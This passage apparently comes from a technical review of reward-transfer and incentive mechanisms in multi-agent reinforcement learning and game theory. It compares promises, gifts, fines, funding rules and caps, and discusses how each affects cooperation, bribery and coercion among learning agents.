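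| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The best total is 3, reached when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Before the game, player 1 makes a binding promise to transfer 20 units of reward to player 2 if exactly that happens. The payoffs for that outcome become −19 for player 1 and 22 for player 2. Player 1 now does better by going straight whatever player 2 does, so player 2 has to swerve to avoid the crash. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, player 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and player 1 never transfers anything.

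The promise works as a commitment because it makes swerving very expensive for player 1, which convinces player 2 that player 1 won't swerve. Player 1 then never pays, so a designer who wants to detect this has to record promises as well as completed payments. The designer also has to choose the baseline carefully, because the game without promises already has both (1, 2) and (2, 0) as equilibria. The promise eliminates (1, 2), which player 2 prefers.

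This trick requires a promise that depends on the giver's own action. If player 1's promise of 20 depended only on player 2 going straight, player 2 would go straight and collect it. The promise must also be binding and visible to the other player. LIO agents cannot make such a promise because they can change their incentives at any time, but agents that use binding contracts can.

*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) studies a leader that can commit to both an action and a set of non-negative payments. With one follower, the leader can compute its best commitment in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the game. For each possible outcome, the leader calculates how much more the follower could gain by choosing a different action, and that is the payment it would need to promise. With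 two or more followers moving at once, the problem is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

### When every player can make promises

It might seem that these problems would disappear if all the players could make promises, since each could then answer the others. Jackson and Wilkie (2002), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, showed that this is often not so. Their model has two stages:

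1. All players announce at the same time what they will pay each other for every possible combination of actions. Player i's promise to player j for the combination $x$ is $t_{ij}(x) \ge 0$. The promises are public and binding.
2. The players choose their actions and receive their payoffs from the game, $v_i(x)$, plus what the others promised them, minus what they promised the others:
$$U_i(x,t) = v_i(x) + \sum_{j \neq i}\big(t_{ji}(x) - t_{ij}(x)\big)$$

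Everyone knows all the payoffs and can make promises at no cost, so if cooperation still fails, neither hidden information nor contracting costs can be the reason.

Jackson and Wilkie's main example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two people can each contribute to a public good.

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row doesn't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

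The obvious solution is for each player to promise the other 2 for contributing. Neither then gains by holding back when the other contributes, so mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. But these promises are not themselves in equilibrium. Suppose Column keeps its promise of 2 while Row promises 1.1 for each contribution, including Row's own. The payoffs become:

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
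|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| **Row doesn't** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Row now does better by not contributing, whatever Column does, and Column's best response is to contribute. Row gets 2.9 instead of 2, Column gets 0.1 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3. By promising to pay if it contributes, Row cancels enough of the incentive Column offers it and so commits itself to free riding, much as player 1 does in Chicken.

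To generalize this, Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it were the only one able to make promises:

$$u_i^s = \sup_{t_i}\ \min_{\mu \in NE(t_i)} EU_i(\mu, t_i)$$

Here $NE(t_i)$ is the set of Nash equilibria, including those with randomized actions, once player i has made the promises $t_i$. Taking the minimum assumes the equilibrium that is worst for player i. In the example, Row can pay Column just over 1 to contribute and then not contribute itself, which gives Row almost 4 − 1 = 3. Column can do the same.

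In a two-player game, an outcome is stable only if it gives each player at least its solo payoff. If one player made promises that held the other below that level, the other could cancel them by promising the same amounts back, then add the promises it would have made alone. In the example, each player would need at least 3, but the highest possible total is 4, so no definite set of promises is stable. The only equilibria are inefficient ones in which the players randomize over their promises.

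For an equilibrium of the original game, this condition is also sufficient: it survives exactly when it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. Other outcomes need some promises to hold them in place, and those promises can change what a player could secure by deviating. To support the actions $x$ with final payoffs $u$, player i must promise player j at least

$$t_{ij}(\hat x) = \max\big[v_i(\hat x) - u_i,\ 0\big] \quad \text{whenever } \hat x_j = x_j$$

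If j does its part, i hands over anything it receives above its agreed payoff. Jackson and Wilkie recalculate each solo payoff with the other player's minimum promises in place. They prove that the players can sustain $x$ and $u$ exactly when each gets at least this modified solo payoff.

For a symmetric prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives the highest total, this condition reduces to a comparison of greed and fear, the two parts of the incentive to defect that Altmann and colleagues distinguish. A player that defects while paying the other to cooperate gains an amount equal to greed but has to pay an amount equal to fear. Mutual cooperation can therefore be an equilibrium exactly when greed is no larger than fear. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so the condition fails. They also give a version in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and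 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Greed and fear are then both 1, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. The same is true of the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used.

In these games, each player supports cooperation by promising to pay the other 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. This promise is a kind of voluntary fine, so a ban on negative incentives still allows agents to penalize themselves.

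A channel can also disrupt a game that had no problem. In Chicken, each player can secure 2 by committing to go straight, but the best total is 3, so they can't both get 2. Neither of the original equilibria therefore survives when both players can make promises. Jackson and Wilkie describe another game with an efficient equilibrium that gives each player 2. Each player's solo payoff in that game is 3, and no equilibrium survives.

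The results are better when only one player's action affects the other. Jackson and Wilkie use Ronald Coase's example of a steel mill that harms a laundry. The laundry can pay the mill to cut its output, and the efficient outcome is an equilibrium. The cleaning example fits this case if A cannot strike and B cannot dump. A pays B just over 2 to clean, and together they get the full gain, though A keeps nearly all of it.

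#### Three or more players

With three or more players, commitments are harder to cancel. Suppose a player promises to pay each of the others a large sum $M$ if it takes a certain action itself. In a two-player game, the other player can cancel this by promising $M$ back. In a three-player game, one opponent alone would have to promise $2M$ to cancel it but would receive only $M$.

Jackson and Wilkie prove that every Nash equilibrium of the original game then survives. The players can also sustain any combination of actions that gives each of them at least as much as some Nash equilibrium does. Mutual cooperation in a social dilemma qualifies, since everyone prefers it to mutual defection. Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party that has no moves or interests of its own and can hold a deposit for them.

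These results show what is possible but not which outcome learning agents will reach, because mutual defection also remains possible. They also assume that players act separately. If all but one of the players can coordinate their promises, they can cancel the remaining player's commitments, and the difficulties of the two-player case return. Dal Bó's committee loses out despite its size because only the buyer makes promises. Giving the channel to only one agent puts the others in a similar position.

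Jackson and Wilkie suggest restricting which promises players can make. Earlier models reached efficient outcomes in public-goods games by allowing only payments proportional to the other players' contributions, which excludes Row's promise to pay for its own contribution. Geffner and colleagues instead have players make promises in small, capped steps.

### How much cooperation is lost without fines

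Jackson and Wilkie note that threats might achieve efficient outcomes that rewards cannot. Sefton and colleagues point out that fines also have a practical advantage, because a threat that works never has to be carried out, while people who contribute because they expect a reward have to receive it. Experiments with people give some idea of how much a designer gives up by ruling out fines. Most use a public-goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pool. The experimenter increases the pool and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each member does best by contributing nothing.

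Sefton and colleagues put 144 students into groups of four for 20 rounds. In each of the last ten rounds, some groups had a second stage in which members could spend up to six tokens, worth 10 cents each, on each other. Depending on the group, members could use a token to take 10 cents from another member, to give them 10 cents, or to do either. Each condition had nine groups, and the experimenters shuffled the order of the members every round so that nobody could build a reputation.

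With rewards alone, contributions rose at first but fell sharply from round 17 and ended below those of groups with no second stage. Members spent 41 percent of their second-stage tokens on rewards in the first of these rounds and only 3 percent in the last. With fines alone, contributions stayed above half of what members had, but the fines were expensive, and these groups earned a smaller share of the possible total than the others. Groups that had both options contributed and earned the most.

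The rewards affected the people who received them, but people stopped giving them. In the reward-only groups, each token received was associated with an increase of about one token in the recipient's next contribution, compared with about a tenth of a token for each fine in the fine-only groups.

Rand and colleagues found a much better result for rewards. Their 192 participants also played in groups of four, but for 50 rounds and with fixed identity numbers, so members knew who had rewarded or punished them. A member could spend 4 units to reward another with 12 or to punish another by taking 12 away. Contributions declined in the groups with neither option but stayed high with rewards, with punishment and with both. Every reward-only group earned more than every punishment-only group. Where both options were available, groups that rewarded more earned more, and groups that punished more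 earned less.

Part of that difference in earnings comes from the design, because each reward created 8 units of new money. Groups could therefore get richer by rewarding each other, whatever happened to the pool. The three kinds of group did not differ significantly in their earnings as a share of the maximum possible. There is good evidence that rewards can sustain contributions as well as punishment can, but weaker evidence that they do better.

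*Reputation effects drive the joint evolution of cooperation and social rewarding* attributes the disagreement between such experiments to two differences. Rewards have worked better when they are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver, and when the same people meet repeatedly and know who rewarded them. Budget-balanced transfers create no new value, so a channel that uses them is closer to Sefton and colleagues' experiment in that respect. The designer can still keep agents with the same partners and show them who paid whom.

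People also use fines against cooperators, a drawback that a model of self-interested players can miss. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. With punishment available, average contributions ranged across cities from 29 to 90 percent of what members had.

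In some cities, participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as themselves just as heavily as they punished free riders. Revenge seems to partly explain this, since across all the cities people punished such contributors more after being punished themselves. Where this was common, punishing free riders raised their contributions less. An artificial agent may have no desire for revenge, but if it gains by fining others, it has no reason to spare those that cooperate.

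The largest experiment suggests that, on average, groups lose little by giving up fines. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested 360 conditions with 7,100 participants, varying 14 features of the game and running each version with and without punishment. In the first set of experiments, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent but reduced efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes fully. In the second set, efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, a difference that could be due to chance.

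Results varied widely around these averages. In the second set, punishment cut efficiency by 44 percent in one version of the game and raised it by 29 percent in another. The best predictor of punishment's effect was whether participants could communicate, though whether they could reward each other also mattered. A designer who can test a channel should therefore compare results with and without fines in the game the agents will play.

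LIO's results in Escape Room are more direct evidence that positive rewards can be enough for learning agents. But LIO's rewards can also shrink over time, as they did in Sefton and colleagues' groups. When people stopped rewarding each other, contributions fell, but the recipient in the asymmetric Escape Room kept pulling the lever at a loss. The problem would therefore show up in total payoff for the human groups but not for the learning agents.

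## Deciding who pays: costly transfers or free rewards

When agents may only reward each other, the designer still has to decide where the rewards come from. If A rewards another agent for cleaning, that reward can be deducted from A's own reward, drawn from an allowance the designer provides, or created without deducting it from anything. This choice affects which acts A will find worth rewarding.

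### Four funding rules

Suppose A gives B an incentive $g \ge 0$.

- Costless reward shaping adds $g$ to B's reward and takes nothing from A:
$$r_A = r_A^{\text{env}}, \qquad r_B = r_B^{\text{env}} + g$$
- LIO leaves both rewards as above but charges A's incentive function, which maximizes
$$J_A - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t g_t$$
- A budget-balanced transfer takes the gift out of A's reward:
$$r_A = r_A^{\text{env}} - g, \qquad r_B = r_B^{\text{env}} + g$$
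- An allowance leaves A's reward alone but limits its gifts to a separate balance $b$:
$$g_t \le b_t, \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t - g_t + \rho\, r_{A,t}^{\text{env}}$$

*Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) compared budget-balanced transfers with two kinds of allowance. Under the fixed allowance, every agent starts each episode with 40 units and earns no more ($\rho = 0$). Under the replenished allowance, agents start with nothing and earn one unit for every two apples they collect ($\rho = ½$). Agents cannot keep any allowance they don't spend.

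Yang and colleagues apply the cost only to the incentive function because agent A's policy does not decide what to give. They found the cost weight $\alpha$ hard to set. If it is too high, the cost drives incentives to zero before either agent can learn what the incentives do. If it is zero, A may give rewards that serve no purpose. In Cleanup, they set it to 0.0001.

Suppose an act by B benefits A by $a$ and costs B $c$. B needs a reward of at least $c$ to do it, so A's decision to offer one depends on the funding rule.

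| Funding rule | A buys the act if |
|---|---|
| Costless shaping | $a > 0$ |
| LIO | $a > \alpha c$ |
| Budget-balanced transfer | $a > c$ |
| Allowance | $a > 0$, the balance covers $c$, and A has no better use for it |

Only the budget-balanced rule ensures that A and B gain in total, provided that B judges its own loss correctly. Without the maximum incentive of 2, LIO's weight of 0.0001 would lead A to reward B for an act even if B's loss were nearly 10,000 times A's gain.

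### What a cost deters

In the cleaning example, A gains 5 from dumping and can bribe B for just over 1, so A would offer the bribe even if it had to pay the full amount. If A gained only 0.5 from dumping, it would still bribe B when rewards were free, and C would lose 6. With a budget-balanced transfer, A would pay more than it gained. Making the giver pay therefore deters bribes for acts that are worth less to the giver than the recipient loses by doing them, but it has no effect on more lucrative bribes, however much they harm C.

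A cost does much less to deter threats. Suppose the channel allows fines, and A must give up 1 for every 1 it takes from B. A threatens B with a fine of 3 unless it cleans, and B refuses with probability $p$. A's expected gain is

$$5(1-p) - 3p$$

which is positive as long as B refuses less than 62.5 percent of the time. If B always gives in, the threat costs A nothing, while an honest payment costs it more than 2 every round. Making incentives costly therefore gives A a reason to prefer threats to payments. A designer who charges for incentives should already have ruled out fines.

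The cost matters more if A decides whether to impose the fine only after B has refused. By then the fine can no longer get any cleaning done that round, so A would rather save its money, and B may not believe the threat. This protection disappears if A can commit in advance or expects to deal with B again. It also disappears if A collects the fine, as in Schmid and colleagues' channel, because A then profits from carrying out the threat. Such a fine is also budget-balanced, so budget balance is a safeguard only when incentives must be positive.

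Making agents give up their own reward to incentivize others also favors agents that already have more. In Cleanup, the harvester has apples to share and the cleaner has almost none, so only the harvester can offer large incentives. Lupu and Precup note that a replenished allowance also gives more influence to agents that collect more. A fixed allowance lets every agent give the same amount. Lupu and Precup's budget-balanced rule let agents give away reward they didn't have, and early in training many gave more than they had gathered. A designer who wants agents to give only what they have must add that limit separately.

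### When recorded rewards rise and real outcomes get worse

Free rewards also have a fault. Suppose a chore would raise A's payoff by 0.1 and lower B's by 1.5, and A gives B a reward of 1.6 for doing it.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reward, as recorded | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Free reward, environment only | 0.1 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Budget-balanced transfer | −1.5 | 0.1 | −1.4 |

With a free reward, both agents' recorded rewards go up, but their combined result in the environment falls by 1.4. If A had to fund the reward itself, it would not make the offer.

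The same problem affects the uneven prisoner's dilemma in which Yang and colleagues' LIO agent got 0 and the ordinary learner got −3. If the LIO agent had transferred 1.5 of its own reward to the learner, each would have ended with −1.5, which is better than the −2 from mutual defection. The same behavior can be exploitation or a fair trade, depending on whether the agent giving the incentive has to fund it.

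Allowances share this fault to a lesser degree, since they also add new reward to the system. Lupu and Precup warn that if the allowance is large enough, agents may focus on gifts and neglect the environment.

### Why agents stop giving

Budget-balanced gifts avoid this fault, but self-interested agents may have no reason to give them. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, proved this for games that agents play once. Each of N players chooses a gift $g_i \ge 0$ at the same time as its move, and the others share the gift equally. Player i's payoff changes by

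$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} g_j$$

These changes add up to zero across the group. Whatever the others do, giving $g_i$ lowers player i's reward by exactly $g_i$ and brings it no benefit, because the others have no chance to respond, so giving is always worse for player i than not giving. In any Nash equilibrium without randomized actions, nobody gives, and the players' moves form an equilibrium of the original game. Every such equilibrium of the original game also remains an equilibrium when gifts are added.

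Gifts can still affect which equilibrium learning agents reach. Wang and colleagues studied Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. If both hunt, each gets 2. A player who forages always gets 1, and a player who hunts alone gets −2, −6 or −10, depending on the version. It is an equilibrium for both to hunt, and also for both to forage. When hunting alone gets −6, hunting is better only if the other player hunts with probability above 7/8, so learners usually end up foraging.

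An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. Wang and colleagues calculated the basins for two players who follow the exact gradient of their expected reward. Gifts enlarged the basin for hunting, and larger gifts enlarged it more.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to gifts making hunting less risky for the recipient. But in their one-shot model, a player receives the other's gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift cannot favor hunting. The effect must come from the payoff a player gives up when it sends a gift. Gradient ascent raises an option's score by its probability times the amount by which its payoff exceeds the average. Costly random gifts lower that average, which boosts both options without a gift, especially the more common one.

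For example, suppose both players hunt without giving a gift 35 percent of the time and forage without giving one 15 percent of the time. The rest of the time they give 10 and are equally likely to hunt or forage. Hunting then yields −1.2 and foraging yields 1, but the average payoff is −5.32, excluding gifts received. The score for hunting without a gift rises by 0.35 × 4.12 = 1.44, while the score for foraging without one rises by 0.15 × 6.32 = 0.95, so hunting becomes more likely relative to foraging even though it yields less. If foraging had been more common, the same effect would have favored foraging.

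Wang and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate the value of each action, and allowed gifts of 10. They ran each version 1,024 times.

| Version of Stag Hunt | Runs ending in hunting, no gifts | With gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone pays −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Hunting alone pays −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone pays −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Four players, −6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
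| Ten rounds, −6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts helped most when hunting was risky, but even in the best cases about four in five runs failed. In the least risky version, gifts made results slightly worse, perhaps because extra actions make exploration harder. All these games had a cooperative equilibrium even without gifts. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has none, and the proof implies that gifts cannot create one.

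Lupu and Precup tested gifts in a much larger game, Harvest, in which ten agents pick apples. Each agent had one beam for giving gifts and another that removed an agent from play for 25 steps. Without gifts, and under both allowances, the agents depleted the apples, and their rewards collapsed between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500 before recovering. Agents with budget-balanced gifts avoided the collapse and reached their best results nearly 2,000 episodes sooner. However, agents eventually stopped giving under all three gift rules.

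Generosity explains only part of this success. During training, agents sometimes had to give at random, and a budget-balanced gift reduced their own reward if anyone was in range. Lupu and Precup think the agents learned early on to remove their neighbors to avoid this loss, then used the skill to limit the number of harvesters. When the researchers disabled both beams, all the groups overharvested, although those trained with budget-balanced gifts declined more slowly. A funding rule can thus raise total reward by teaching agents to attack each other, which matters to a designer worried about coercion.

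In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) found gifts equally fragile in repeated games. Their agents estimated the value of their actions with a simulated quantum circuit. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents with budget-balanced gifts soon stopped giving and settled into mutual defection. A fixed allowance of 10 produced brief periods of cooperation and high inequality. Agents did far better with MATE, a protocol in which they exchange fixed tokens that raise or lower the recipient's reward without reducing the sender's own. With the best version of MATE, both agents cooperated more than 87 percent of the time.

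This comparison does not show that free rewards are better, because MATE differs in other ways. Its agents follow a fixed rule for when to send a token, while the gift-givers had to learn that giving was worthwhile. MATE also allows negative tokens, which are fines.

### How a promise differs from a gift

Even if gifts cannot change the equilibria of a one-shot game, promised payments can solve the prisoner's dilemma because a promise commits the giver before the recipient acts. In the usual version of the game, suppose each player makes a binding promise to pay the other 1.1 if the other cooperates.

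| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.9, −1.1 |
| **Row defects** | −1.1, −1.9 | −2, −2 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. When both cooperate, the payments cancel out. Geffner and colleagues use a similar example in which promises of exactly 1 make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

If the players could only choose gifts after moving, a player who had received cooperation would save 1.1 by giving nothing. Each player would foresee this and defect. In Wang and colleagues' game, each player chooses a gift and a move at the same time, so a gift cannot depend on what the other player does. Their proof covers gifts of this kind but not promises that the giver must keep.

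Repeated play makes the difference between costly transfers and free rewards smaller. Wang and colleagues point out that it can create new equilibria in which one agent's behavior depends on receiving gifts. The other agent then has a reason to give, to keep the recipient cooperating, but this reason disappears when the relationship is about to end.

LIO falls somewhere in between. It pays B automatically according to B's action, but A is committed to the terms for only one round of training and can then change them. This helps explain why LIO succeeded where learners with a "send a reward" action struggled, and why its recipients can end up working for less than their costs.

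Binding promises do not solve every problem, even without the strategic misuse that Jackson and Wilkie describe. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives an example in which only the sender knows which of two equally likely states holds, and the receiver chooses an action. For the best outcome, the receiver must choose a different action in each state. If both players commit to payments at the same time, or the sender commits first, their combined payoff in equilibrium is at most 2.5. They can get the same 2.5 without payments if the receiver ignores the sender and always takes the same action.

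### Committing to share a proportion

A promise does not have to name particular acts. Agents can instead agree before play to share a fixed proportion of whatever they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the smallest proportion that makes cooperation the best choice for everyone. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains a player 1, while cooperating gives the other player 3. If both keep a proportion $s$ of their rewards and hand over the rest, a player gains $s$ by defecting and $3(1-s)$ by cooperating. Cooperation is better when

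$$3(1-s) > s, \quad \text{or} \quad s < \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Each player therefore has to give away just over a quarter of its reward. In the version of the game that Yang and colleagues used, cooperating gives the other player only 2, so each would have to give away just over a third.

With more players, it matters who shares with whom. Willis and colleagues consider three players in a circle, where cooperating costs a player 1 and benefits only the next player, by 3. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards. If each shares only with the player who helps it, they can keep 3/4. For larger games, the team finds the best arrangement by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints. All these results require a currency that the agents value equally and a binding agreement made before play.

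The sacrifice can be much larger in complex games. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to act selfishly, then gradually increased how much of their reward they shared. In one game with seven agents, the average total reward was 208 when the agents kept 46 percent of their rewards, 295 when they kept 33 percent, and 540 when they kept 29 percent. The results at 46 percent varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation of 231.

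Sharing rewards has two drawbacks in the cleaning example. First, A can make cleaning worthwhile for B by giving it more than 40 percent of A's reward of 5, but A also earns 5 when B dumps, and dumping costs B less, so B will dump. B would choose cleaning only if it also bore more than a sixth of the 6 that C loses from dumping. Second, agents who share rewards also share losses. If A's reward is negative, B receives a penalty, so requiring positive shares does not guarantee positive incentives.

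### Learned sharing

Newer methods let the shares change during play. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, introduced LASE, in which each agent gives away a changing proportion of its reward. Agent i's total reward is

$$r_i^{\text{tot}} = \sum_j w^{ji} r_j$$

where $w^{ji}$ is the proportion of agent j's reward that goes to agent i, including what i keeps of its own. An agent gives more to those whose actions have helped it more than it expected, based on its prediction of what they would do.

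In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LASE agents each cooperated about 93 percent of the time. In a version of Cleanup with four agents, one did all the cleaning, earned nothing from the environment and got all its reward as gifts from the other three. On a scale where 1 means equal rewards, LASE scored 0.802, compared with 0.496 for agents trained to maximize the group's total reward, though those agents earned more overall. LASE does not contradict Wang and colleagues' proof, because a formula sets its gifts, so an agent cannot choose to keep its reward when that would earn it more.

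Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, also uses a formula. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected announces its latest reward. Its neighbor subtracts this from its own average reward. DRIVE adds the difference to the first agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbor's. If A gets 0 by defecting while B averages −3 by cooperating, the difference is −3, so the two swap rewards and A has no reason to defect. Because the transfers grow and shrink with the rewards, DRIVE, unlike LIO, keeps working when the payoffs change scale.

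With two agents, these transfers are budget-balanced, but DRIVE works here by fining A. The fine also depends on what B reports, so an agent that understated its average reward could take more from its neighbor than intended.

LASE has a similar weakness, which Kong and colleagues did not test. The size of a gift depends on how the recipient's action compares with what the giver expected, and this expectation plays a role much like the expected course of events in Nozick's account of coercion. Suppose B strikes A half the time, and each strike reduces A's reward by 4. When B holds back, A is better off by 2 than it expected. LASE divides this by 4, the difference for A between B's best and worst actions, so A gives B half its reward. If B had never struck, A would expect no strikes and give B nothing for holding back.

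## Setting budgets and caps

The designer can also limit the size of an incentive, regardless of who funds it. A cap can apply to a single incentive or to the total an agent gives in a round or an episode, or it can limit an incentive to a multiple of an agent's own reward. A badly chosen cap can block honest incentives and let bribes through.

### What a cap applies to

The maximum reward in LIO limits each transfer from one agent to another. A recipient's total is the sum of these transfers, so in the five-player Escape Room, where the maximum is 2, one agent could collect up to 8 from the other four in a single step.

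*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) capped fines as well as rewards. It added a planning agent that could raise or lower each player's reward by up to 3, so the difference between what a player got for cooperating and for defecting could change by as much as 6. If a channel allows both payments and fines, the cap should apply to this difference. Suppose A may pay B at most 1.5 and fine it at most 1. Cleaning costs B 2, so neither the payment nor the fine is enough on its own to make B clean. But A can offer the payment for cleaning and threaten the fine for idling, which gives B a combined incentive of 2.5.

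A budget caps the total an agent can give in an episode. Kölle and colleagues gave each agent a budget of 10 for an episode of 50 rounds, with gifts of 1, so an agent could give in at most a fifth of the rounds. A budget limits the total damage a giver can do, but it also gives the giver more reason to induce acts that require only small gifts. Suppose A can give away 10 of its own reward per episode and gives B slightly more than B loses by each act. The less B loses per act, the more acts A can induce before its budget runs out.

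| A spends its 10 on | Rounds of work | A's net gain | C's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning, at 2.5 a round | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Dumping, at 1.25 a round | 8 | 30 | 48 |

With the budget, dumping is three times as profitable as cleaning at these prices, compared with one and a half times without a budget.

A cap can also depend on the giver's reward. In Kong and colleagues' method, an agent gives away a proportion of what it earns at each step, so it can never give more than it has just earned. This prevents debt, but it can leave an agent unable to give when it needs to. For example, an episode of Cleanup starts with no apples, so under such a cap the harvester has nothing to offer when it first needs a cleaner.

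A cap on the proportion of rewards that agents can give away must also be high enough to allow cooperation. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) found that players must give away at least a third of their rewards in the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt studied. In the worst case, each of $n$ players must give away $(n-1)/n$ of their rewards, which is nine-tenths for a group of ten.

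### Limits on promises and limits on payments

In the Chicken example, player 1 promised 20 but paid nothing, so a limit on completed payments would not have stopped it. A limit on promises would have. Player 1 gets 1 by swerving when player 2 goes straight and −10 if they crash, so the promise has to exceed 11 to make swerving the worse choice. Similarly, the vote buyer has to promise each decisive voter more than 3, even though it ends up paying each of them only 0.1.

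A limit on payments can have the same effect if the channel blocks any payment above it and all the agents know this, because no agent would then believe a larger promise. LIO's maximum works this way. It is built into the output of the incentive function, so it applies to every reward the function could give, including rewards for acts the recipient never takes.

The results of Baumann and colleagues show that the sums paid can be a poor measure of how much incentives influence behavior. Their planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation was common, fining defection became cheaper, so the planner stopped rewarding mutual cooperation. As defection grew rarer, the incentives it handed out shrank towards zero. In some games the players still needed the planner to keep them cooperating, so the incentives were still affecting behavior even though the planner was handing out almost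 none.

Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, studied a limit on promises that depends on the giver's payoff. For every combination of actions $x$, player i's promises to all the others must satisfy

$$\sum_{j \ne i} t_{ij}(x) \le \max\{0,\, v_i(x)\}$$

where $v_i(x)$ is player i's payoff from the game. The limit applies to each outcome separately, since a player never has to keep promises for two different outcomes at once. In Chicken, it would cut player 1's promise from 20 to 1.

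The same limit does not sustain cooperation in Jackson and Wilkie's public-goods game. Yamada lets players refuse payments as well as promise them. Suppose the players are about to cooperate, but Row refuses every payment Column offers and promises Column 1.5 if Column contributes and Row doesn't. Row earns 4 in that outcome, so the promise is well within the limit.

| | Column contributes | Column doesn't |
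|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Row doesn't** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row now does better by not contributing, whatever Column does. Column's best reply is to contribute, which gives Row 2.5 instead of 2. Yamada shows that the players can reach efficient outcomes if each can make its acceptance of payments depend on what the other has promised. They can do so within the limit as long as nobody's final payoff is negative.

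Yamada's limit also depends on where zero falls on the payoff scale. In the prisoner's dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, no payoff is above zero, so the limit would prevent agents from promising anything. Adding 3 to every payoff would allow some promises without changing the strategic problem.

### The usable window

If an act costs B an amount $c$, B will do it only for a payment above $c$. A cap $K$ therefore allows the cooperative act and blocks the harmful one only if

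$$c_{\text{cooperative}} < K \le c_{\text{harmful}}$$

The recipient bears both losses. The cap does not account for the harm to C, so it is no stricter for a very harmful act than for a mildly harmful one.

In the cleaning example, cleaning costs B 2 and dumping costs it 1, so the window is empty.

| Cap on each payment | Cleaning | Dumping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 1.5 | Blocked | Allowed |
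| 2.5 | Allowed | Allowed |

A cap of 1.5 blocks the only use of the channel that benefits everyone but still allows the bribe. In the example, A would choose dumping anyway, so the cap only removes an option it wasn't using. But suppose cleaning is worth 6.5 to A instead of 5. Without a cap, A pays just over 2 for cleaning and keeps almost 4.5, more than the roughly 4 it could get from dumping. The total is 4.5. With a cap of 1.5, A can no longer buy cleaning, so it buys dumping and the total falls to −2, which is worse than with no cap or with no channel at all.

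A cap can block a harmful act and still allow a helpful one if the harmful act takes more effort from the recipient. If carrying the waste a long way to dump it reduced B's reward by 3, a cap of 2.5 would allow cleaning and block dumping. A designer could get the same result by penalizing B 2 for dumping, but a designer who can detect dumping could simply ban incentives for it.

The reward that agents lose by cooperating or doing harm also varies between agents and over time. The cap must be higher than the most any agent loses by cooperating, but no higher than the least any agent loses by doing harm, so the range of workable caps shrinks as agents become more varied. The cap should also be set somewhat above its minimum. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent loses 1 by cooperating, but a LIO agent in early training may also reward defection. If it gives 0.5 for defecting, it must give more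 than 1.5 for cooperating, so a cap of 1.2 would prevent the recipient from learning to cooperate.

A cap near the lower edge also sets a maximum wage. If A can give B at most 2.1 for cleaning, B can get at most 0.1 out of the cooperation gain of 3, however well it bargains.

Some experimental evidence suggests that both very small and very large incentives fail. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) tested values from 0 to 8 for the tokens that agents exchange in MATE, using the Coin Game, where an agent cooperates by collecting its own coins and leaving the others'. Small tokens left the agents selfish, and very large ones also failed to produce cooperation. The range that worked narrowed as the group grew from two agents to six. A value of 1 worked in every version except the one with scaled-down rewards.

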